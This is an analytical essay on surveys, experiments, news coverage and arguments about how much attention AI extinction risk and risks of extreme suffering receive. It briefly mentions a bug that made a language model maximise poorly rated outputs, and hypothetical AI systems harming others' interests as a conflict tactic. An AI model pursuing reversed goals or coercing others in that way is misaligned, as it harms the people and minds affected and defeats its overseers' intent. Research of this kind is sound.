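The best-known figure for expert opinion comes from the 2023 edition of that series, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading technical venues. Everyone who completed the survey was asked two questions that covered extremely bad outcomes. One asked them to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better than people, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other, which had three randomly assigned versions, asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

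| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Grace argues from this agreement that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. The medians are close, but one pair is in the wrong order. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. The researchers' median and mean estimates were nevertheless higher for loss of control. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, which would be an example of the availability heuristic among people with substantial mathematical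 training.

The medians also agree partly because people tend to answer in round numbers. Grace points out that the answer at the 45th percentile was also 5%, so the median holds even if some unconcerned people dropped out. But when that many people give the same answer, two groups can differ a fair amount and still share a median. The means, which range from 9% to 19%, show more of the difference.

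Her evidence against self-selection is stronger. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI risk frightened them. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much.

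These estimates may not be accurate. Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and superforecasters have given much lower figures. Grace adds that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. More than half of the researchers asked thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many experts therefore seem to believe in the classic pattern of informed experts and a misinformed public, even though the typical expert gives catastrophe a higher probability than most engineers would accept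 for a bridge failure.

### Asking an open question

O'Donovan's team wanted to avoid suggesting any risks to respondents, so in June and July 2024 they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They then sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

Malicious use was the most common concern, appearing in 10.6% of researchers' answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Hype appeared in 5.1% and existential risk in 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and that the debate about safety has given speculative risks too much prominence.

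The 3.4% depends partly on the choice of categories. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) each had their own category. One respondent in the safety category warned that AI as capable as humans is approaching and that we are not ready. Adding these four categories to the 3.4% gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may belong to more than one category and some were probably about milder problems. At 12%, the subject would be roughly level with malicious use and far from a majority concern.

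Each team thinks the other asked its questions badly. O'Donovan's team object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides the variety of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This criticism is fair only for the extinction questions, because Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. According to Grace, half of the respondents answered questions about such everyday risks before they saw any mention of extinction.

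Grace mostly criticizes the sample. She gives O'Donovan's response rate as 4%, against 15% for her own survey, and faults the team for not reporting efforts to reduce non-response bias and for excluding about a fifth of completed surveys. O'Donovan's team report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invitations. The 4% figure counts only the 4,260 who were included in the analysis. The 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who entered any answer, so the fair comparison is with 7.6%. The AI Impacts rate is still twice as high, and AI Impacts also paid its respondents, which should have brought in more people with no strong interest in the topic.

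Better sampling would not close the gap between 5% and 3.4%, because the first is the probability of extinction a typical researcher states and the second is the share of researchers who name extinction as a worry. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried most about misinformation because it is already here, the median would be 5% and nobody would mention extinction. If 3% of researchers were almost certain of extinction and everyone else thought it impossible, 3% would mention it and the median would be zero. Critics therefore can't use the open answers to show that researchers think extinction negligible, nor does the 5% show that researchers worry about it a great deal.

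Someone who sincerely believes there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and who judges by expected deaths, should find it hard to name a worse AI risk, so the other worries researchers name still need explaining. Researchers who say 5% may only be politely saying "unlikely". They may also take a question about "worries" to be about their working lives, or their concern may respond weakly to the size of a harm. Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap between stated probability and priority when they asked members of the public about extinction from any cause. Asking the same researchers about both the probability of extinction and their worries, and asking those who gave 5% or more why they named something else, would help separate these explanations.

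### Open answers from the public

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The polling company YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but had people choose up to three threats from a list.

| Cause | Named without a list (2024) | Picked from a list (2023) |
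|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who named AI was about half as large when they had to think of answers themselves as when they picked from YouGov's list. The true effect is probably bigger, because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while people using the list seem to have picked about two on average. Most shares should therefore have been higher in the open survey, and those for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events were. The nuclear share was lower, but that category left out war in general, which many people named instead.

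Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. AI may not occur to people as a cause of extinction, although they find it plausible once someone suggests it, which would be an effect of availability. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case open questions would undercount the people who worry about it. An earlier American survey by the same organisation asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was around 1%.

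That 15% is three times the researchers' median for roughly the same period, even though the researchers' question also covered disempowerment. The public therefore looks more alarmed than the experts about the probability, as it did over nuclear power. But few people in either group bring the subject up unprompted. In the open questions, the British public was asked about extinction and had to think of AI, while the researchers were asked about AI and had to think of extinction. Both surveys date from the summer of 2024. After the news coverage of 2026, either group might name the danger more often now, even if nobody's estimate of its probability has changed.

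## Message experiments and records of where attention goes

Few people in the 2024 surveys mentioned extinction from AI unprompted. Yet critics had complained since 2023 that talk of extinction was crowding out more urgent problems.

### The distraction argument

Editors, legislators and funders can deal with only a few problems at a time, and a warning that AI could kill everyone is more gripping than a report about a biased hiring program. According to the distraction argument, attention and money therefore go to a speculative disaster instead of to people AI already harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in Scientific American in 2023, and also called many AI papers from corporate laboratories junk science. The editors of *Nature* told readers that year to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment,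 disputed that demand. Britain's House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They want attention to move from the worst possible outcome to how companies and governments are building AI into society now. Their main American example is SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harms. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring extinction fears into American policymaking, which is odd because he is one of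 the best-known opponents of those fears.

The argument that extinction warnings distract from current harms combines a causal claim with a judgement about what deserves attention, and the causal claim is easier to test. Even if warnings take time away from current harms, that is a distortion only if those harms deserve the time more, which depends partly on how likely extinction is.

### Five headlines about extinction

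*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the main test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Participants in Studies 1 and 3 were American, and those in Study 2 were half American and half British. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, each with the article's opening lines. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

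Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was whether the outcome would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if headlines had no effect, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

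| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
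| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also rose, though only one rose clearly. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post responding to the study, treats this pattern as normal and advises readers to assume that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false unless someone shows otherwise.

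The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which the distraction argument predicts. It only just misses the threshold after adjustment. Study 3 was larger and found no fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the data are compatible with any effect from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as Study 2's therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

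The measures make distraction hard to detect. Someone who rates two risks on separate scales can raise both ratings, but an editor has limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in the first two studies, which force a choice, but they used the separate ratings to judge the distraction hypothesis. Participants had also lived through a year of extinction warnings before the first experiment, so five more headlines may have added little to any existing distraction.

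Critics mostly care about hearings, laws and grants. A legislator may be as worried about biased hiring programs as she was a year ago while her committee spends the whole autumn on rogue AI.

### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a longer and more personal kind of message. They surveyed an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026, before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

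About 180 people came, and 89 gave answers to both surveys that could be matched. In each survey, they picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

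| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views the most. The fall among experts comes from only two people. However, respondents described their familiarity after the event, and someone who had just heard an hour of new arguments might decide she had known only "a little" beforehand.

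People who choose to attend a talk with that title are an unusual audience. Their estimates started at around 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the survey's question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% did afterwards. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and that people may feel pressure to report a higher number after such a talk. They had no comparison group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

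People should change their minds when they hear good arguments, so a rise doesn't by itself indicate distortion. But everyone knew from the title which side Soares would take. If they had allowed for this beforehand, they should have moved down about as much as up on average. Instead, 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down, which suggests that either the arguments were better than people expected or something other than their quality influenced the audience, such as fear or politeness. The survey didn't measure fear. It also didn't ask about present harms, so it can't show whether the talk distracted anyone from them.

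### Which messages mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think the public ignores extinction warnings about AI. All four work for advocacy, campaigning or policy organisations, and they want more public pressure for AI regulation. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find forecasts of rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they engage poorly with dangers far from their own experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk.

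In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 screens of four messages and, on each screen, chose the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

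The results fit the third explanation much better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they are about death. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to a surge in Google searches for "AI suicide" after news of a 16-year-old's death in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. People evidently don't avoid every AI story that involves death, but they may need to be able to picture the death.

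This method only ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place might still persuade people. When a theme has just three messages, the wording of one can also shift the theme's average, as when an unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Averages are also a doubtful guide to political movements, which often depend on a small number of very committed people. A message that turns five people in 100 into activists and has no effect on the rest may achieve more than one that most people mildly approve of.

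Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, suggests other reasons for inaction. He thinks people struggle to keep in mind both that something is awful and that it is very unlikely, so they focus on one and overreact or underreact. With extinction, some are so frightened that they go into denial. Others think nothing can be done, feel that it isn't their responsibility, or round a tiny probability down to zero. A more frightening message would make denial worse, while people who treat the probability as zero need evidence about it. Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking can't be used to tell these groups apart.

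Their strategy reverses the distraction argument. They hope that worry about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the effort could stall at measures like age limits for chatbots. But they also recommend vivid stories of present harm, however rare the harm is. This deliberately exploits the availability heuristic and could distort attention as much as an exaggerated warning about extinction.

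### How private fear becomes a public agenda

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson and colleagues describe how a society's reaction to an event can be far larger or smaller than the direct damage would suggest. News of the event passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, agencies, activists and friends, who filter it, strengthen or weaken parts of it, and pass it on. People then respond by protesting, avoiding a product or demanding regulation, and those responses become news too. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would probably kill nobody, but the accident brought stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power around the world.

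Concern about an event spreads further if the event seems to be a sign of worse to come. A train crash may kill many people and cause little alarm because people understand trains, while a small mishap in an unfamiliar system suggests that nobody controls it. The amount of coverage matters even when the coverage is balanced. Kasperson and colleagues add that repeated stories draw attention away from competing problems, a general form of the distraction argument. Amplification can also fail, as they think it did for radon and smoking.

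Proponents of the social amplification approach deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, because they count the social consequences as part of the risk. On this view, a strong reaction to a minor AI incident is not a mistake just because the direct harm was small. The approach doesn't predict which incidents will cause a strong reaction. A later review by its proponents, *The social amplification of risk framework*, calls it a conceptual framework, not a theory.

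*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) reports an experiment in which messages were passed along 14 chains of eight people. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy and seven discussed food additives, which participants dreaded less. The first person in each chain read balanced articles and wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on. Over the whole chain, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the additive chains. However, the difference between the two trends was not significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that dread makes messages turn negative faster. Perceived risk rose about equally for both topics.

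The researchers split each chain at the sixth position and gave one branch the original articles again. Messages in that branch became more accurate but not clearly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. People who knew more about the subject passed on fewer negative statements, so education may help.

In an availability cascade, repetition itself makes a claim seem plausible. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, see two motives behind it. People with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and people who want approval repeat what others are saying, whatever they privately think. As more people speak up, examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely.

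People can each have good reason to follow others and still reach the wrong answer as a group. Suppose people announce in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Both answers are equally likely to be right, and each person has private evidence that points to the right one 60% of the time. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even when her own evidence points to "safe", because it is outweighed two to one. Her answer therefore reveals nothing about her evidence, so the fourth person should also agree, as should everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next person. The chance that the first two are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the chance that both are right is 36%. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer 16 times out of 52, or about 31% of the time. Even when a hundred people agree, their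 answers may reflect the evidence of only two of them.

The same problem arises when many articles repeat a single number. Hoes and Gilardi say the AI researchers' 5% estimate of extinction is frequently cited, but a reader who sees it in 20 articles has still seen evidence from only one series of surveys. In a worse case, recounted by Sandman, the *Stern Review*, a British report on climate economics, had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction purely for a modelling exercise. The Global Priorities Project called the figure an estimate in a 2016 report, and *The Atlantic* based an article on the resulting claim that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a road accident to kill the average person. After an online critic traced the error, the group and the magazine published corrections.

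Cascades can also favour the other side. Some of the British adults who left AI off their lists of extinction threats may have feared looking silly, and if everyone who worries keeps quiet for that reason, the worry will seem rare. The distraction argument spread through journals and parliaments before Hoes and Gilardi ran what the University of Zurich says was the first systematic test of it. None of this makes either claim false. Kuran and Sunstein stress that campaigns that set off cascades often do good by bringing neglected problems to public attention.

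### News coverage

The best evidence on attention outside surveys comes from the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used an AI model to list the harms described in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Among 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described some negative impact, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and election misinformation, 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and bias, and 7.24% covered existential risks. The model's labels were only moderately accurate, and the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. Even so, extinction is very unlikely to have dominated the news over the whole period, though it could have done so for a few months in 2023 without raising the average much.

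*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three leading American newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage as led by industry and mostly positive. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries and found more emphasis on extinction and loss of control in right-leaning outlets, though misinformation made up about 21% of coverage in both left- and right-leaning American outlets. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. Such comparisons can evoke catastrophe in an article about something else, so counts of topics may miss some of what frightens readers.

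A big enough story can push others out of the news. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, examined 20 years of American risk news and found less coverage of other risks during the "War on Terror" and the COVID-19 pandemic. But these were only two of the 14 major events in the analysis, and AI extinction has never received nearly as much coverage as either. One AI scenario would more easily displace another, since specialist reporters have limited time, but Bryce's analysis doesn't separate AI stories by scenario.

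Even a large share of coverage would not prove that attention is distorted. News outlets favour what is new, and an article that ridicules fears of extinction counts the same as one that spreads them. The counts also don't include estimates of how likely or how bad each outcome is, so they can't show whether 7% is too much. Someone who judges by expected deaths and puts the chance of extinction at 5% would find that share far too low, while someone who thinks extinction is impossible would find it too high.

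A topic's share of coverage can also change for unrelated reasons. If extinction features in 100 of 1,000 AI articles one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share falls from 10% to 5% even though the number of articles about it rises by half. Something similar may have happened to AI incidents. The OECD, which tracks them through news reports, says they are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A conference talk on the same monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes the relative rate as stable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents into 14 themes and shows some, such as synthetic media or privacy, rising or falling relative to others. The report is useful for comparing current harms, but a monitor of incidents can't show how much attention goes to extinction, which hasn't happened.

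### Money, laws and polls

No consistent data series seems to divide AI funding by scenario, so the evidence comes from individual grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings made headlines, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Funding for this work didn't collapse, but it might have grown faster without the warnings.

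Government action gives mixed evidence on whether catastrophic AI risks distract from current harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered matters related to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing current harms. Counting bills by topic would not show which risks get the most attention, because a safety-testing law may cover both fraud and loss of control, and one long fight like that over SB 1047 can take more of a legislature's time than a dozen undebated bills. Nobody appears to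 have tracked how many hours legislators spend on each AI scenario.

The publicised AI agent incidents of 2026 should be a good test of social amplification, since they involve an unfamiliar technology and suggest that worse may follow. The AI Incident Database (2026) noted a pronounced cluster of them in its roundup for February to April. General concern in Pew's June survey was no higher than in 2023, which suggests that those early incidents had little effect on it. Reuters later reported a rise in pessimism, but it was within the poll's margin of error. Neither question was about loss of control. A proper test would need a pollster to ask about loss of control, and how likely people think it is, in the same words every month and compare the answers with the number of stories about each incident.

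## Arguments about whether risks of extreme suffering get too much or too little attention

Pollsters ask people about extinction and job losses, and researchers count news stories about both, but few people have directly measured how much attention risks of extreme suffering (s-risks) get. The main figure available is an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks. So few people may still be enough if s-risks are extremely improbable or nobody can do much about them. The debate therefore relies mainly on arguments rather than data. Most of these arguments, including several against giving s-risks priority, come from a small group of researchers who want to reduce s-risks.

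### Three kinds of s-risk

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group.

An incidental s-risk is a by-product of some other aim. The people or AI systems responsible don't want anyone to suffer, but they don't care enough to choose an alternative. Baumann compares this to factory farming, which exists because people want cheap meat, though he considers its scale too small to count as an s-risk. A future equivalent might involve artificial minds. If such minds learn faster when their mistakes hurt, a company could run billions of them in pain because it is efficient. An advanced AI system might also simulate huge numbers of people in detail to predict how real people will behave.

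In an agential s-risk, someone inflicts the suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to force an opponent to give in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds the "near miss", in which developers try to make an AI system care about preventing suffering and a small error reverses the goal. A bug at OpenAI once caused a low-stakes case of this by making a language model maximise the outputs people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

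Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same could be true on a great many other planets. Baumann finds this kind less worrying than the others because there is no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

### Reasons to expect neglect

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, makes the fullest case that people underrate risks of extreme suffering (s-risks). It was published by the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk. Althaus and Gloor think people avoid thinking about horrible possibilities. Wishful thinking makes outcomes people dislike seem less likely than the evidence warrants, and optimism bias leads them to expect too many good events and too few bad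 ones.

People also have less motivation to think about s-risks than about utopia or extinction. Working towards a utopia is inspiring, while thinking about vast suffering every day can be depressing. Extinction threatens people and their families, so even selfish people have a reason to prevent it. The victims of an s-risk would probably live far in the future, and many might be strange or very simple minds that evoke little empathy. People who avoid the subject also don't learn how an s-risk could happen, so it continues to seem far-fetched to them.

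Two years before devoting a chapter of *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) to cognitive biases, Baumann listed two problems with large numbers in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020). One is scope insensitivity, which Quist thinks is even stronger for future people than for people alive today. The other is proportion dominance, the tendency to find it more worthwhile to help 10 people out of 10 than 10 out of 100. Cutting suffering from 10 units to none likewise feels better than cutting it from 100 units to 90, although both remove 10 units. This makes work on s-risks seem less worthwhile, because it usually aims to make a terrible future less terrible rather than free of suffering.

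Althaus and Gloor also mention the disjunction fallacy. An s-risk could come about in many ways, and people who find each one improbable tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will happen. If each of ten independent routes has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. But the routes may not be independent, because many require very advanced AI, the settlement of space or artificial minds that can suffer. If all ten depended on a single condition that had a 1% chance of being met, the chance of at least one could not exceed 1%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues, however, that the routes do not all depend on the same condition, since proof that digital minds are impossible would not rule out industrial animal farming on a cosmic scale.

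Psychologists have documented all of these biases, but there is little evidence that they affect views of s-risks. The optimism study that Althaus and Gloor cite was about events in people's own lives, and Schubert and colleagues found that Americans were hardly utopian about humanity's future. Baumann points out that there is also a pessimism bias, and he doesn't know which is stronger overall.

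Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, told them privately that they expected future happiness to outweigh future suffering by a million to one. Such a ratio is hard to defend. If a bad future would contain as much suffering as a good one would contain happiness, even a 1% chance of the bad future limits the ratio to 99 to 1, and a million to one requires near certainty that the bad future won't happen. Optimists could reply that a good future would contain more happiness than a bad one would contain suffering, because people would deliberately fill the best futures with happiness, while most suffering would be a by-product and therefore less concentrated. Althaus and Gloor agree that the ratio is probably above one, perhaps by quite a bit.

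### Reasons to expect inflation

Stories about s-risks could have the opposite effect. Max Daniel's 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute opened with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, a man wants a digital copy of a woman's mind to run its owner's home. When the copy refuses, he speeds up time for it, and it endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. In Sentientism's interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, Baumann suggested the same series to anyone who wanted something more concrete.

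Both men knew the drawbacks of such examples. Daniel told his audience that the story would almost certainly never happen and that evil intent was only a tiny part of what should worry them. Baumann kept the examples in his typology short because he thought a detailed scenario would invite availability bias. But people who hear Daniel's story may well remember the prisoner without the caveats.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than a less specific one that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion of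 Poland was only one of the events that could accompany a suspension. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied this finding to large catastrophes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that people will ever run digital copies of human minds. If they do, there is a 10% chance that they will use the copies as servants, and if that happens, a 10% chance that they will routinely punish the copies by speeding up time. The whole story has a probability of 0.2%. Each detail makes the story easier to picture, but the last two each make it ten times less likely.

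Baumann names two other biases that could lead people to give s-risks too much weight. People may overestimate how much control they have over the distant future. They may also treat a plausible assumption as if it were certain, which he calls belief digitisation. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent assumptions should be only 33% sure of a conclusion that needs all five, but a well-told argument can easily leave them feeling about 80% sure. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that people often exaggerate the benefits of precautions against frightening but improbable harms, so if fear adds to these errors, people may also spend too much on prevention.

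The case for inflation has as little direct evidence as the case for neglect. Nobody appears to have tested whether a story about torture raises people's estimates of s-risks. It could lower them, because Baumann finds that any specific example may sound speculative or absurd to some listeners. Inflation is most plausible among specialists, who chose the subject, have spent years thinking about such scenarios and want their work to matter. Baumann mentioned confirmation bias in his interview as a reason people ignore s-risks, but it could just as easily lead his colleagues to overrate them.

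### Too much fear of cruelty, too little of indifference

People could exaggerate some s-risks and neglect others if they fear deliberate cruelty too much and incidental suffering too little. A torturer is easier to picture and more frightening than a data centre full of minds that suffer because nobody thought to check whether they could. Baumann called agential s-risks, in which an agent causes suffering deliberately, "even more disturbing" than incidental ones.

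The table gives invented numbers for two scenarios. In the first, a ruler deliberately torments artificial minds. In the second, an economy runs on artificial workers whose suffering nobody intends. The perceived probability is ten times too high for the first and ten times too low for the second.

| Invented figures | Deliberate cruelty | Incidental suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of victims if it happens | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | – |
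| Actual probability | 0.01% | 1% | – |
| Expected victims | 1 billion | 10 billion | 11 billion |
| Perceived probability | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Expected victims as perceived | 10 billion | 1 billion | 11 billion |

The overall level of concern is correct in this example, so a poll that asked only about "futures of extreme suffering" would find no distortion. But someone who divided a budget in proportion to perceived harm would spend 91% of it on the scenario that deserves 9%. This matters because the two scenarios call for different precautions. Keeping sadists out of power wouldn't help workers whom nobody wants to hurt, and research into whether AI systems can suffer wouldn't stop a ruler who wants them to suffer.

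Deliberate harm could still be the more likely source of extreme suffering. Daniel thought evil intent unimportant, but he meant people or AI systems that want suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries about AI systems that harm each other's interests as a tactic in a conflict, without valuing suffering. Baumann classes such threats as agential. If conflict turns out to be the most likely route, people who fear deliberate harm most will have ranked the risks correctly, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

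### Explanations that don't involve bias

People may have considered s-risks and still put other problems first, possibly because they value future happiness highly. Althaus and Gloor describe this as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness that someone thinks makes up for one unit of suffering. Take a person who expects the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If her exchange rate is 10, the future is well worth having, and preventing extinction looks like an excellent use of her time. If it is 1,000, the same future would be worse than none. She can make either judgement without being wrong about the facts.

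Values can also lead people to give s-risks more weight than their expected harm would suggest. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, only to benefit someone else. He thinks it can be right to put pedestrians at slightly more risk by driving a little less carefully than usual to get an injured person to hospital, but not just to make someone's pleasure more intense. He concludes that efforts to fill the future with happy lives should generally avoid raising the risk of large-scale severe suffering. His argument resembles the concern with consent that Slovic found in lay people's judgements, and it would justify extra attention to s-risks even from someone who felt no dread. But the size of the risk still matters for Knutsson, since the less careful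 driving is acceptable only because it adds little risk for pedestrians.

In an online "ask me anything" session with Baumann, a reader described comments by people who thought no amount of happiness could outweigh even a one-in-a-googol chance of a minute in lava. (A googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros.) Someone who thinks a minute of such pain is worse than any happiness is good will reject every gamble that includes it, however small the chance, so this view isn't necessarily probability neglect. But it is very hard to live by, because driving to a restaurant for pleasure carries a far greater chance of burning in a crash.

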